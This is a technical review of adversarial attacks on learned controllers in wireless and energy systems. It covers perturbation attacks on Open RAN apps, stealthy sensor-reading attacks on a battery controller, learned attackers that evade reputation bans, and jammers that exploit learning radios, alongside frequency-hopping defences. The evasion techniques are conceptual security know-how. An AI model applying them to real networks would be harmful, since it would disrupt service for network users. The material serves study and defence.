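Open RAN is a mobile network architecture that lets operators combine equipment and software from different suppliers. Operators can run control applications that read measurements from shared databases and adjust the network. Some of these applications react within 10 milliseconds to a second, and others work over minutes or hours. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, point out that independently developed applications may act on the same resources and conflict with each other, even without an attacker.

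Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, studied what a malicious application could do once an operator has admitted it. Their application could read the victim application's inputs and decisions, which was enough to train a copy of its neural network. It could also write to the shared measurements, so it used the copy to design a digital perturbation and added it to them. The attacker therefore had nearly the same control over the input as in the 2017 Atari experiments, but gained it through permission to write to the data rather than by breaking in.

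One application that was attacked looked for jamming in pictures of the radio spectrum. Designing a separate change for each picture took 1.4 or 4 seconds, depending on which model the attacker used as a copy of the application's own, so most pictures would have passed through unaltered. The attacker instead computed one pattern in advance to use on every picture. In tests over the air, this pattern hid a real jammer from the application. The wireless network then kept a fixed transmission setting instead of adapting to the interference, so more data arrived damaged and less got through.

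The other victim saved power by switching off cells when demand was low. The table shows how often a universal pattern made this victim choose wrongly, and how often the victim made the choice the attacker wanted, when the attacker used the most successful copy.

| Largest change to any input | Any wrong decision | The attacker's chosen decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 15% |
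| 0.2 | 35% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 69% |

In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at peak time. Their users moved to a cell that was already busy, and data rates dropped sharply.

This application's inputs describe how much of each cell's capacity is in use. If they run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.5 can make a cell that is 80% full look 30% full. An operator could catch such an error by comparing the reported figure with the amount of data the cell is carrying. Smaller changes would be harder to notice, but they worked much less often.

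Gajjar and colleagues tested two standard defences. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the smoothed outputs of the first, hardly helped the jamming detector. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data, nearly doubled the average change the attacker needed to make, but the attack still succeeded. It did so even though the defender had the advantage of generating its training examples with the same type of network the attacker used. Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring the shared data and the applications' behaviour instead, but they didn't test this.

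Some attackers need only permission to read data. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an authorised subscriber to a network's live statistics passed them to a jammer. The jammer transmitted only when the statistics showed it was worthwhile, and did about as much damage as a constant jammer while using much less energy. The subscriber never altered anything, so data integrity checks wouldn't have detected the attack.

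### Damage and detection in an energy controller

False data also has to look plausible over time, which limits how much damage it can do. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) measures this trade-off on a simulated controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. The attacker could alter the controller's sensor readings, for example through a compromised sensor or an insecure local network, and in the main tests also knew the controller's weights.

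Without an attack, the building used 88% as much electricity as it would have with no learned controller. Simple attacks changed about 99% of the controller's decisions but raised this figure only to 91–93%, because charging the battery slightly too much does little harm. An attack that aimed for the worst possible decision at every step raised it to 327%, but changed the temperature readings by several degrees each time, which anyone looking at the data would notice.

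Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore designed an attack that tries to reverse the controller's decision, so that the battery charges when it should discharge. They reduced the changes to the readings until a statistical test could no longer distinguish the altered readings from the originals. The attack then raised consumption by nearly 10% for one type of controller. But the same test detected the attack when they applied it to the differences between successive readings, because the false readings, though plausible individually, varied too much from hour to hour.

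A defender would find this harder in practice, because the test compared a whole year of altered readings with the true ones. A real operator has only past data to compare against, and weather and habits change. An attacker might also need to act for only a few hours.

The vulnerable controllers could set any rate of charging. Another controller, which chose from 20 fixed levels, was much less affected. The least detectable attacks raised its consumption by only about 3%, and it performed as well as the others when there was no attack. Fixed levels probably help because a small change in the input often isn't enough to move the controller to a different level. Adversarial training also reduced the effect of attacks, but it made the controller less efficient when there was no attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues don't recommend it for this building, though they think it could make sense for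 a large storage facility.

An attacker who didn't know the weights could train a copy from past readings and decisions. To cancel the entire benefit of the controller with fixed levels, this attacker needed changes about four times as large as those the statistical test could already detect.

One building can't disturb a power grid. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of the Polish grid in which control of less than 5% of total demand could cause cascading failures if the timing was right. An attacker would have to deceive a great many battery controllers at once to control that much demand.

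### Sensors that learn to stay in the network

A network can also judge its members by their behaviour and ban those that seem dishonest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attacking Wireless Sensor Networks* (Parras, Hüttenrauch and colleagues, 2021) simulated attackers that learned to evade such bans. The attackers were ordinary members of the network and had no information about how its defences worked. They received only a record of their own recent actions, whether they had been caught, and, in some versions, the same information about the other sensors.

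In the first network, sensors report how much radio energy they measure, and a central computer decides whether a channel is busy. Attackers exaggerate their readings so that the channel seems busy when it is free. The computer gives each sensor a reputation:

reputation = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Here r counts the reports that the computer classifies as honest, and s counts those it classifies as false. The computer bans a sensor whose reputation falls below 0.5. A sensor that starts with 100 honest reports can send 100 reports classified as false before the next one gets it banned. Like a jammer saving a limited battery, the sensor can build up its reputation and choose when to attack.

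Attackers could sometimes succeed without learning. When 10 of the 20 sensors were attackers, they could report the highest possible energy every time. The computer then always classified the channel as busy and banned nobody, because it rates each sensor partly on what the others report. But with three attackers among 13 sensors, even the best learned strategy made the channel seem busy only about as often as in a network without attackers.

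In the second network, sensors share the channel by each waiting a random time before transmitting, and attackers gain an advantage by waiting less. The central computer compares each sensor's last five waiting times with the expected pattern. The table shows how much data 10 honest sensors sent, in kilobits. The last column is for the strategy learned in the most successful of ten training runs.

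| Other sensors in the network | All follow the rule | All transmit constantly | All use the learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 327 | 253 |
| 3 | 212 | 331 | 161 |
| 10 | 131 | 328 | 28 |

Transmitting constantly backfired, because the computer soon banned the attackers and left more room for everyone else. A single learned attacker achieved almost nothing, but ten of them reduced honest traffic by 79%. The computer banned about two thirds of these ten on average, and Parras and colleagues think that some may have accepted a ban to benefit the others, since they all shared the same reward.

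The attackers needed 500 rounds of training, each with 10,000 time steps, and the network had to let them back in after every ban. If bans were permanent, they would have to practise in a simulator of the defence or keep joining under new identities. Parras and colleagues also expect that attackers that learn this slowly would have problems with a defence that changes after an attack.

### Admission, identity and rate limits

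Noise tolerance is of limited use when the observation is accurate. A policy that ignores small errors in another drone's position still has to react to the drone itself. Ignoring other agents entirely can hurt performance against normal opponents. The runner that couldn't see its opponent almost always beat the adversarial blocker but lost 78% of its games against a normal one.

Access controls don't have this drawback. If an operator removes an application's unnecessary permission to write measurements, that application can no longer carry out the attack on the power-saving application, however sensitive the neural network is. Open RAN already requires applications to prove their identity with certificates, and the network can restrict each application to the data it needs.

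But Gajjar and colleagues list several ways for an attacker to get past these rules. A malicious function can stay inactive during the checks and start working later, and most implementations don't monitor what an application does after admission. Operators also make mistakes when they assign permissions. Some applications need to write data, for example because they prepare measurements for others. An application that behaves strangely may only be in conflict with another honest one, as Lu and colleagues' warning suggests, so an automatic ban could itself disrupt the network.

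Rate limits restrict how much harm each participant can do, but they work only if identities are hard to obtain. Suppose a depot has 20 charging bays for delivery robots, and each customer may book one at a time. One malicious customer can block 5% of the bays. If anyone can open an account for free, one person can open 20 and block every bay. Requiring a deposit or a registered vehicle would make this more expensive but would also keep out some honest customers. A group of real customers acting together could still fill the depot without breaking any rule.

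Nobody can check who joins in on a public road. A learned traffic signal that favours the longest queue will give a green light to ten cars deliberately circling the block, just as it would to ten ordinary cars. Rate limits also don't stop an attacker who needs only one well-chosen action. The adversarial blocker won by lying down, and the second drone has to occupy the landing pad only once.

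## Does frequency hopping still protect when a policy chooses the channel?

A radio that hops between channels at random loses only a small share of its messages to a jammer that can't cover every channel. This holds even if the jammer's operator knows how the radio chooses channels, as long as they can't predict the next one. A policy trained to send as much data as possible can lose this protection, because training makes it use the best channels more often and a jammer can learn which ones they are.

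### What random hopping guarantees

Suppose a radio has K equally good channels, and a jammer can block M of them in each time slot but has to pick them before the slot begins. If the radio uses each channel with probability 1/K, independently of its earlier choices, then

chance of a hit = M/K

whichever channels the jammer picks. The drone from the first section has 16 channels, so a jammer that blocks one of them stops 6.25% of its commands.

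Neither side can improve on a hit rate of M/K. While the radio hops uniformly, the jammer hits equally often whichever M channels it blocks. If the jammer also picks uniformly at random, every channel is equally risky, so the radio gains nothing by preferring one. If the radio prefers some channels, a jammer that knows this can block the M channels it uses most and hit more often than M/K. The game value, the result a defender can guarantee against the best-informed attacker the rules allow, is therefore 15 out of 16 commands for the drone, or 93.75%.

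Random hopping also makes long interruptions rare, which matters more to a controller than the average loss. With one of the 16 channels blocked, the chance of losing any particular ten commands in a row is about one in a trillion. With eight blocked, it is about one in a thousand, and a run that long would happen about five times in a 400-second flight.

Using every channel equally often doesn't by itself protect a radio from jamming. A radio that steps through sixteen channels in a fixed order spends equal time on each, but a jammer that works out the order can hit it every time.

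### When some channels are better than others

Real channels differ in quality. The following example uses invented values and doesn't come from a published study. Say a radio has three channels, on which a message is worth 1, 1 and 0.8, and the jammer blocks one of them. A message on a blocked channel is worth nothing. The radio wants the mix of channels with the best worst case:

guaranteed return = max over p of min over j of Σᵢ pᵢ · R(i, j)

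Here pᵢ is the share of slots in which the radio uses channel i, and R(i, j) is the value of a message on channel i when the jammer blocks channel j. A jammer that knows the mix will block the channel that contributes most, so the best mix makes all three contribute equally:

p₁ · 1 = p₂ · 1 = p₃ · 0.8

The shares must add up to 1, so they are about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. Whichever channel the jammer blocks, the other two together contribute 0.615.

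| How the radio chooses | Share of slots on each channel | Return without a jammer | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always channel 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Uniform hopping | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.933 | 0.600 |
| Best mix | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 | 0.923 | 0.615 |

The radio's best mix uses the weakest channel most, because the jammer gains less by blocking it. The jammer does best by blocking each good channel 38% of the time and the weakest 23%, which limits the radio to 0.615 however it chooses channels.

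This works only if the weaker channel is worth at least 0.5. Below that, the radio would do better to ignore it and split its time between the two better channels, which guarantees 0.5.

A radio may do better against a particular jammer by abandoning the strategy that guarantees a minimum return. In *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) report that a policy that learns faster than the jammer achieved 10% more throughput than that strategy. They also point out that abandoning the strategy can bring the return below the guaranteed minimum.

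### Why training for reward makes a radio predictable

In the example, training without a jammer gives the policy no incentive to use channel 3. Even a small difference in channel quality has this effect, because ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

Littman explained in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that when the environment follows fixed rules, there is always a best policy that never needs to choose at random. An opponent who can adapt may be able to defeat any such policy, as in rock, paper, scissors.

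Littman tested this on a simple football game on a grid of 20 squares. Two policies trained by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, won over 99% of their games against a random opponent. When Littman froze them and trained a new challenger against each, they won none. Two policies trained by minimax-Q, a variant that looks for the random mix of actions with the best worst case, won 35% and 37.5%. They should have reached 50%, but Littman thought they hadn't finished learning.

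Engineers often add an entropy bonus to the reward to discourage a policy from settling on a single action. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In the three-channel example, a bonus of 0.2 times the entropy leads to shares of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, which guarantee only 0.547. A larger bonus moves the shares closer to uniform, but no entropy bonus leads to the best mix, because that mix uses the worst channel most often and an entropy bonus never makes a policy do that.

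Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) showed in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that such a bonus guarantees protection against an imaginary opponent who may change the rewards within certain limits. In their formula, an opponent who lowers the reward for one action has to raise the reward for another. A jammer that blocks a channel doesn't improve the others, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The right size of bonus is also hard to know in advance. In the simulations of *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), some entropy helped policies trained on altered rewards, but too much made them worse.

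Some researchers have assumed that learning makes a radio harder to predict. Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks*, give this as a reason to use learning algorithms, since these keep adjusting to the spectrum. But their simulated jammer attacked at random times and didn't try to predict anything, so the simulations don't test the claim.

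### A learned policy that hops almost evenly

Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, trained a small neural network to choose among 16 channels, given only the drone's current channel. The simulated jammer counted how often the drone had moved from one channel to another and blocked the most likely next channel. The reward was up to 1 for a clean transmission and −2 for a jammed one, plus a "diversity bonus" of 0.02 times the entropy of the drone's channel use.

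After 1,400 hops the drone was using the channels almost equally, with an entropy of 2.65 out of a possible 2.77. Grekhov and colleagues conclude that it had learned uniform random hopping. But their entropy measure ignores the order of the channels, so it can't distinguish random hopping from a fixed cycle.

The drone's success rates suggest that it wasn't hopping at random. They rise from 87.5% after 200 hops to 96.9% after 1,400, and they fit a running total since the start of training. If they are a running total, the jammer hit the drone's channel 42 times in the first 600 hops and only twice in the next 800, compared with about 50 times in 800 hops if the drone had hopped uniformly. The drone still chose at random 5% of the time, which alone would explain two or three hits, so the jammer almost never guessed the drone's deliberate choices.

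The drone's success rate is above the game value of 93.75%, which no policy can beat on average against a jammer that plays well, so the drone had probably found a pattern that this jammer couldn't follow. A jammer that remembered more than the current channel, or gave more weight to recent hops, might have learned the pattern. Grekhov and colleagues name the simple jammer as a limitation. They also describe it inconsistently. In one place they say it returns to the drone's previous channel 80% of the time, and a drone could mostly avoid that jammer by always changing channel.

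The diversity bonus probably contributed little. Perfectly even use of the channels earns at most 0.055 per hop, so avoiding a single hit is worth more than the bonus from 36 hops. One hop barely changes the overall entropy, so the bonus gives the drone almost no guidance about which channel to pick next. The penalty for hits is the more likely cause, but Grekhov and colleagues don't report a run without the bonus. All 16 simulated channels were equally good on average, so the experiment left out the main reason for a policy to become predictable.

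Grekhov and colleagues also claim that hopping based on truly random numbers is "fundamentally vulnerable" to a jammer that learns. This is wrong if the choices are uniform and independent, because past hops contain no information about the next one. Even after watching a million hops, the jammer would still hit one in 16. A policy that exploits a weak jammer can lose fewer packets than that, but the paper reports no test of random hopping against the same jammer.

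### Error correction for the same drone

Grekhov and colleagues also calculated how many packets the trained drone would lose if it added error-correcting codes, which use extra bits to repair a limited number of damaged ones.

| Packet size | No correction | Corrects 1 bit | Corrects 2 bits | Corrects 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1.3% lost | 0.08% | 0.005% | Almost none |
| 10,000 bits | 8.1% lost | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.00004% |
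| 100,000 bits | 19% lost | 14% | 12% | 4.7% |

A little error correction helps short packets a lot, and adds 1% or 2% more data to a 1,000-bit packet. It helps long packets much less. The paper's discussion puts the loss of 100,000-bit packets below one in 100 billion with one or two corrections, but its table gives 12% to 14%.

These figures also appear to come from hops that the jammer missed. They are averages over the last 100 hops, and jamming a channel in this simulation damages at least 2% of the bits, so a single jammed hop would have raised the average error rate far above the level in the table. The results therefore show how well the codes handle ordinary fading. The codes would be little use against jamming, since a jammed packet of 1,000 bits would contain about 23 errors or more, and the strongest code repairs ten.

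### Putting a limit on the risk

A radio can also favour good channels while limiting its chance of a hit. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, do this by giving each channel k a risk h(k), which is the probability that the jammer blocks it in the coming slot. If the policy uses channel k with probability p(k), then

hit risk = Σₖ p(k) · h(k)

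For example, say a policy uses three channels 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the jammer blocks them with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The hit risk is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.41. If that is above the chosen limit, the method looks for the closest set of probabilities that meets it, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution multiplies each probability by a factor that shrinks as the risk grows:

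new p(k) ∝ p(k) · e^(−λ·h(k))

The method raises λ until the hit risk falls to the limit. With a limit of 0.34, the shares in the example change from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 32%, 44% and 24%. The original shares still affect the new ones, but the policy uses the riskiest channel much less.

Chen and Zhou simulated 12 channels, with a jammer blocking one in each slot. A radio that hopped uniformly at random would land on the blocked channel in 8.3% of slots. The table shows results against their strongest jammer, which used the same information about the channels as the radio.

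| Method | Data delivered | Slots hit |
|---|---|---|
| AUFH-EXP3++, an older hopping method | 2.44 Mbit/s | 8.9% |
| LC-Tsallis-INF, a learner that ignores the jammer's preferences | 3.23 Mbit/s | 17.2% |
| Chen and Zhou, risk ignored | 3.23 Mbit/s | 16.1% |
| Chen and Zhou, risk considered in learning | 3.23 Mbit/s | 13.5% |
| Chen and Zhou, risk limited to 11% | 3.11 Mbit/s | 10.8% |

The learner that ignored the jammer's preferences was jammed twice as often as a uniform hopper would be. It still delivered about a third more data than the older hopping method, because the better channels more than made up for the jamming. That trade-off suits a file transfer, where the radio can resend lost packets.

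For a controller, the limit is more useful than the average. It applies in every slot, whatever happened before, so the chance that the jammer hits every slot in a given run of ten is at most 0.11¹⁰, or less than one in three billion. Fading and other users of the channel cause further losses. A learner without such a limit might take most of its hits in a few bad stretches, even if its average is acceptable.

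When Chen and Zhou tightened the limit from 14% to 8.5%, almost the level of uniform hopping, the radio delivered 17% less data.

The paper's two headline figures come from tests without a jammer, so they show only that the method is good at choosing how to model the channels, not that it protects against jamming. The method combines two learners, one that fits a single formula to all conditions and one that fits separate formulas to different conditions. In a test where separate formulas worked better, the combination recovered 95.5% of their advantage. In another test, where they worked worse, it avoided 77.7% of the harm.

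### Knowing what the jammer will do

The guarantee also assumes that the radio knows h(k), the exact probability that the jammer will block each channel. In the simulations, the radio gets the jammer's preferences from a public forecast before every slot, and only the jammer's final, random choice stays hidden. A real jammer would not publish its preferences, so the radio would have to estimate them from past attacks.

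This knowledge helps a lot against a predictable jammer. When the jammer swept through the channels, it hit the method with the 11% limit in 4.8% of slots, compared with 8.3% for uniform hopping.

A radio that misjudges the jammer can be jammed more often than one that hops uniformly. Suppose a jammer blocks the first of three channels for a while, and the radio concludes that it always will. The radio then splits its time evenly between the other two. If the jammer switches to one of those, it hits the radio half the time, rather than a third of the time under uniform hopping. An attacker who knows the method could fake a preference for one channel to cause this error.

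Chen and Zhou prove that if every estimate is within ε of the true risk, the hit risk exceeds the limit by at most ε. With a limit of 11% and errors of up to 10 percentage points, the hit risk is guaranteed to be at most 21%, about two and a half times the 8.3% that uniform hopping guarantees without any estimates. They acknowledge that their results depend on accurate risk estimates and on a jammer that doesn't react to the radio's current choice, and they leave learned forecasts and tests on real radios to future work.

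### A secret shared with the receiver

The receiver has to know which channel to listen to without the jammer knowing it too. Usually, as *Silence is Golden* (2013) describes, both radios calculate the next channel from a shared secret using a cryptographic hash function, so the choice looks random to anyone without the secret.

The same method works when the channels are used unequally. In the three-channel example, both radios could turn the secret into a number between 0 and 1, then use channel 1 if it is below 0.31, channel 2 if it is between 0.31 and 0.62, and channel 3 otherwise. Even if the jammer knows these shares, it can't predict the next channel.

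A policy that keeps learning makes it harder to keep both radios on the same channel, because they need the same channel shares at the same moment. If one misses an update, they may end up on different channels. Zhang, Wu and Hu put the policy at the receiver, which sends each choice to the transmitter over a control link, but that link needs its own protection against jamming.

Grekhov and colleagues say their drone needs neither shared keys nor synchronisation, but their simulation counts a hop as a success whenever the jammer picks a different channel, even if the receiver is on the wrong one. If the drone and the ground computer each chose one of 16 channels at random, with one blocked, only 5.9% of commands would arrive, or about one every 0.68 seconds.

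A receiver that listens to all channels at once avoids this problem but still needs a shared secret. Wiese and Papadimitratos (2015) proved in *Frequency hopping does not increase anti-jamming resilience of wireless channels* that without one, such a receiver can receive messages reliably only if the sender has more power than the jammer. The same is true of a single fixed channel, so hopping adds no resistance, although it can raise the data rate when the sender is stronger. Roughly, a jammer with enough power can imitate a genuine message, and the receiver can't tell which is real. With a shared secret, some data gets through even if the jammer is stronger.

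The radios also have to agree on the secret before they can use it. A drone's owner can load it before take-off, but two radios with no prior contact would have to exchange it over the channel that the jammer is attacking. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) describes a way around this, in which both radios hop independently until they land on the same channel and then exchange keys. This works, but *RIS-Jamming* (2023) notes that it makes establishing a key much slower.

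### Enough channels, and fast enough hops

Hopping helps only if there are enough usable channels. If other users occupy 12 of the drone's 16, a jammer that blocks one of the remaining four hits a quarter of the commands. A policy that has learned to use only four channels has the same problem, even if the other 12 are free. In Chen and Zhou's simulations, going from 8 to 32 channels lowered the hit rate from 20% to 5% for the version that considers risk but sets no limit. Some devices can't hop at all. Abdolkhani and colleagues give the example of a device that may use only one licensed channel, and their policy adjusts the device's power and transmission times.

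A jammer can also spread its power over all the channels, but this weakens its effect on each. In the radio-link example from the first section, a jammer lowered the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio from 10 to 1. If it spread the same power evenly over 16 channels, the ratio would be 6.4 on each. It would need 16 times the power to lower the ratio to 1 on all of them.

The M/K guarantee no longer applies if the jammer can wait to see which channel the radio uses. The jammer in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one channel, listens to it and interferes if it detects a transmission, so it still has to guess where to listen. A faster jammer that needs 50 microseconds per channel could check all 16 channels in 0.8 milliseconds. If each of the drone's commands takes 2 milliseconds to send, the jammer could find the channel and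 jam the rest of the command, however randomly the drone chose the channel.

Radios may not need to hop in every slot against a slower jammer. *Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2021) describes an equilibrium in which the jammer sweeps through the channels and the radios stay on each channel for a set number of slots.

The drone would have to hop many times within each command, perhaps thousands of times a second, to escape the fast jammer. Its policy runs only 25 times a second, so it couldn't choose every hop. The policy could set how much of the time to spend on each channel and leave the hops to a simple circuit that draws them from the shared secret.

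## Who gains when the policy and the jammer both keep learning?

An adaptive policy changes its behaviour during use in response to what it observes. A radio with such a policy can learn to avoid a jammer, but the jammer decides which messages fail and so controls part of the feedback the radio learns from. In simulations from 2020, a jammer used this control to limit a learning radio to a 14% success rate.

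### The 2020 experiment

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a radio that picks one of 16 channels in each time slot. Two channels are good at any moment, and messages on the other 14 fail. After each slot, there is a 95% chance that the good pair changes to the next one in a fixed order. The radio isn't given the order, and its only feedback is whether the channel it just used was good.

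A neural network chose the channel based on the radio's last 16 observations. After 500,000 slots of training, it found a good channel about 95% of the time, which is roughly how often the pattern moved on as expected. In most of the tests without a defence, the radio also tried a random channel in 10% of slots to adapt to changes. With this exploration, it succeeded in just over 85% of slots.

The jammer was a second learned policy that blocked one channel per slot, choosing at the same moment as the radio. It had no access to the order of the good channels or the radio's weights, and it listened for 200,000 slots before its first attack. Its reward was highest when it jammed the radio on a good channel. Calculating that reward requires information about whether the radio used the same channel and whether the message got through, which Wang and colleagues assume the jammer can get from signal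 levels or acknowledgements.

Policies like this radio's are easy to predict. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Jamming Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Multichannel Access*, Zhong, Wang and the same two colleagues trained a small network to predict the next channel from the previous three. It learned from only 50 examples recorded from a policy similar to the radio's and was right 88% of the time.

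The jammer attacked in cycles of at most 2,000 slots:

1. It jams the channels it expects the radio to use, and the radio's success rate collapses.
2. Once the rate is below 30%, the jammer keeps jamming but stops learning. The radio is now trying many bad channels, so following it would only teach the jammer bad predictions.
3. When the rate climbs back above 30%, the radio has begun to find a new policy, and the jammer goes silent.
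4. Without interference, the radio soon returns to its old policy. The jammer reloads its own original policy, retrains it for 200 slots and attacks again.

The attack depends on the jammer pausing. Zhong, Wang and colleagues explain that a jammer that keeps attacking and retraining gradually becomes less effective, because its network drifts away from what it first learned and its new training data comes from a radio that is performing badly. The radio can then recover to a success rate as high as 50%. When the jammer instead goes silent, the radio abandons its new policy before that policy works well.

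Over many cycles, the exploring radio succeeded in 14% of slots on average. Wang and colleagues then limited the jammer to attacking in only 30% of slots, and it chose those where it was most confident of its prediction. The most common attack length was one slot, and no attack lasted more than ten. These attacks still reduced the radio's success rate to 34.6%.

In 100 slots, the limited jammer can block at most 30 of the radio's 85 successful messages, which would leave 55. Only 35 got through, so the radio must have lost the other 20 by choosing worse channels. A jammed good channel looks like a bad one to the radio, so each jammed message adds a false entry to its recent observations and its training data.

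The radio did better when a looser threshold let the jammer use more of its attack allowance, because the extra attacks were often unnecessary and made the jammer easier to predict.

### Three ways to confuse the jammer

Wang and colleagues tested three defences against the jammer without its 30% limit.

| Defence | Success rate | What the radio needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Nothing |
| Random choice, adjusted by feedback | 39% | To learn after each hit whether the channel had been good; about 30% without this |
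| A copy of the jammer | About 90% | A jammer that learns by the expected method, and time to train the copy |
| Switching between dissimilar policies | About 52% | Time to train both policies before the attack |

In the random defence, the radio's network ranks the channels by how likely they are to be good, and the radio picks among them with set probabilities. A rule adapted from industrial control then adjusts these probabilities using the success rate over the last 10 and the last 200 slots, and its recent trend. When the rate is low, the radio favours the most promising channels. When it is unusually high, the jammer is probably listening, so the radio uses worse channels more often to spoil the jammer's training data. This works without any assumption about how the jammer learns, but the radio loses some messages as a result.

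The radio can copy the jammer because the jammer's task is to predict the radio's choices, and the radio has a complete record of those. The radio uses its preferred channel unless the copy predicts a hit there, in which case it picks at random from the ranked list. The copy chose the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time. The real jammer's training then broke down, probably because its predictions kept failing in the slots where they would otherwise have been right.

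Wang and colleagues call this defence robust because changing the copy's rewards altered the result by less than 2%, and changing the size of its network made no difference. But these tests varied only the copy. The real jammer used the same learning method throughout and was not designed to account for the defence.

The two dissimilar policies came from retraining two versions of the radio's network until they shared few moves from one channel to the next. One version mostly moved to neighbouring channels and the other mostly skipped them. The training also encouraged both to use the same set of channels, because a jammer could otherwise learn one combined pattern that worked against both. Every 2,000 slots, the radio switched versions if its success rate had fallen below a threshold such as 40%. Without a jammer, the versions succeeded in 80.5% and 71.5% of slots, so the original policy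 remained the better choice in normal use.

### How much of the 90% would survive a better jammer?

Wang and colleagues don't compare their results with a game value, but we can infer one from their set-up. Suppose both sides know which two channels are good, and the jammer blocks one of them. This is random hopping with two channels, so the game value is 50%, and each side can guarantee it by choosing between the two at random.

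The 90% result is therefore evidence that this jammer was weak. A jammer that knew the order of the channels could toss a coin in each slot instead of trying to predict the radio. The radio's copy of the jammer would then be useless, because there would be no pattern to copy. Switching between policies probably relied on the jammer's mistakes too, because it did slightly better than 50% even though the radio knew less about the channels than this calculation assumes.

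The undefended radio succeeded only 14% of the time. Choosing at random between the good channels would have more than tripled that rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the radio had to discover the good channels from feedback that the jammer was corrupting. Before the attack, however, the radio had known the pattern well, and learning under attack made it lose most of that knowledge.

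### Telling an attack from a changed environment

A sudden drop in success doesn't prove there is a jammer. The channels may instead have started to change in a new order, in which case the radio should retrain as quickly as possible. If there is an attack, though, retraining during it may help the jammer.

Wang and colleagues simulated such a change by shuffling the order of the channels. Both dissimilar policies failed almost completely because neither fitted the new order. Under attack, switching between them had kept the success rate at around 55% from the start, and never below 20%. The radio can therefore try the two policies first. If its success rate recovers, it treats the cause as a jammer and changes to the stronger defence, the copy of the jammer. If the rate stays near zero, it retrains without a defence. The copy can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because the radio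 eventually reached a success rate of about 90% with it in both.

In the simulation, the radio confirmed the attack 8,000 slots after it began. The drone from the first section sends 25 commands a second, so at one slot per command this would take more than five minutes. The test also covered only one kind of change, a complete reshuffle of the channels. If only a few channels changed places, the old policies might still partly work, and the radio would mistake the change for an attack. An attacker strong enough to defeat both policies could make the radio mistake an attack for a change in the channels, and the radio would then retrain with no defence.

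A test that starts only when success collapses could miss a more cautious jammer, which might never cause a sudden drop. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), a detected jammer has to search for the radio again on a new channel, so it has to weigh disruption against the risk of detection.

### Retraining until the radios stop transmitting

Retraining can also fail when the jammer never stops to let the victim recover. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2021) simulates two transmitter-receiver pairs that share four channels. In each slot, each transmitter picks a channel and one of five power levels, or stays silent. The transmitters try to maximise their sum rate, the total of log₂(1 + SINR) over both links.

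The jammer could block two channels at once, using a transmitter's maximum power on each. In some slots it listened instead, to find out which channels were busiest, and it also overheard the receivers' reports of their data rates. After 20,000 slots of training, 4% as many as the radios had needed, it cut their sum rate from 8.4 to less than 1.5. A perfect jammer, which always picked the radios' channels, did hardly any better.

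A central computer then retrained the radios' policy under attack. The sum rate swung up and down and finally collapsed, after about 500,000 slots in one run and 1.45 million in another, because the radios had learned to stay silent. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar explain that when the jammer leaves only two channels free, the radios often get a high reward if just one transmits, since the two then can't interfere with each other. Both radios share this reward, so staying silent looks like a good action, and eventually neither transmits much.

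Their defence used the same retraining, but the computer saved 72 versions of the policy along the way and selected eight that moved between channels in different ways. The radios loaded these in turn, changing about every 90,000 slots, so each version trained too briefly to collapse. The average sum rate rose above 5.

The trained jammer was less effective against the eight policies than a jammer that picked its two channels at random had been against the original policy. In one run, its training collapsed and it hardly ever found the right channels. An attacker who noticed this could go back to choosing at random, so the defence can't count on the jammer staying this weak.

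### Jammers that react without learning

In more recent work, learning often looks more successful because the jammer follows a fixed rule. The jammer in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* responds only to signals above a threshold strength. On a single channel, it lowers this threshold after a slot in which it stayed silent and raises it after one in which it jammed. The transmitter doesn't know the threshold but learns to keep its power just low enough to avoid detection.

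The learning transmitter's total reward was 36,552, compared with 429 for one that always used full power. That is a weak baseline, because full power always sets off the jammer. By the paper's formulas, a transmitter fixed at 19% of full power would never have been detected and would have earned about 30,700. Learning was still valuable, since choosing that setting requires knowing the jammer's thresholds, but most of the gain came from using less power.

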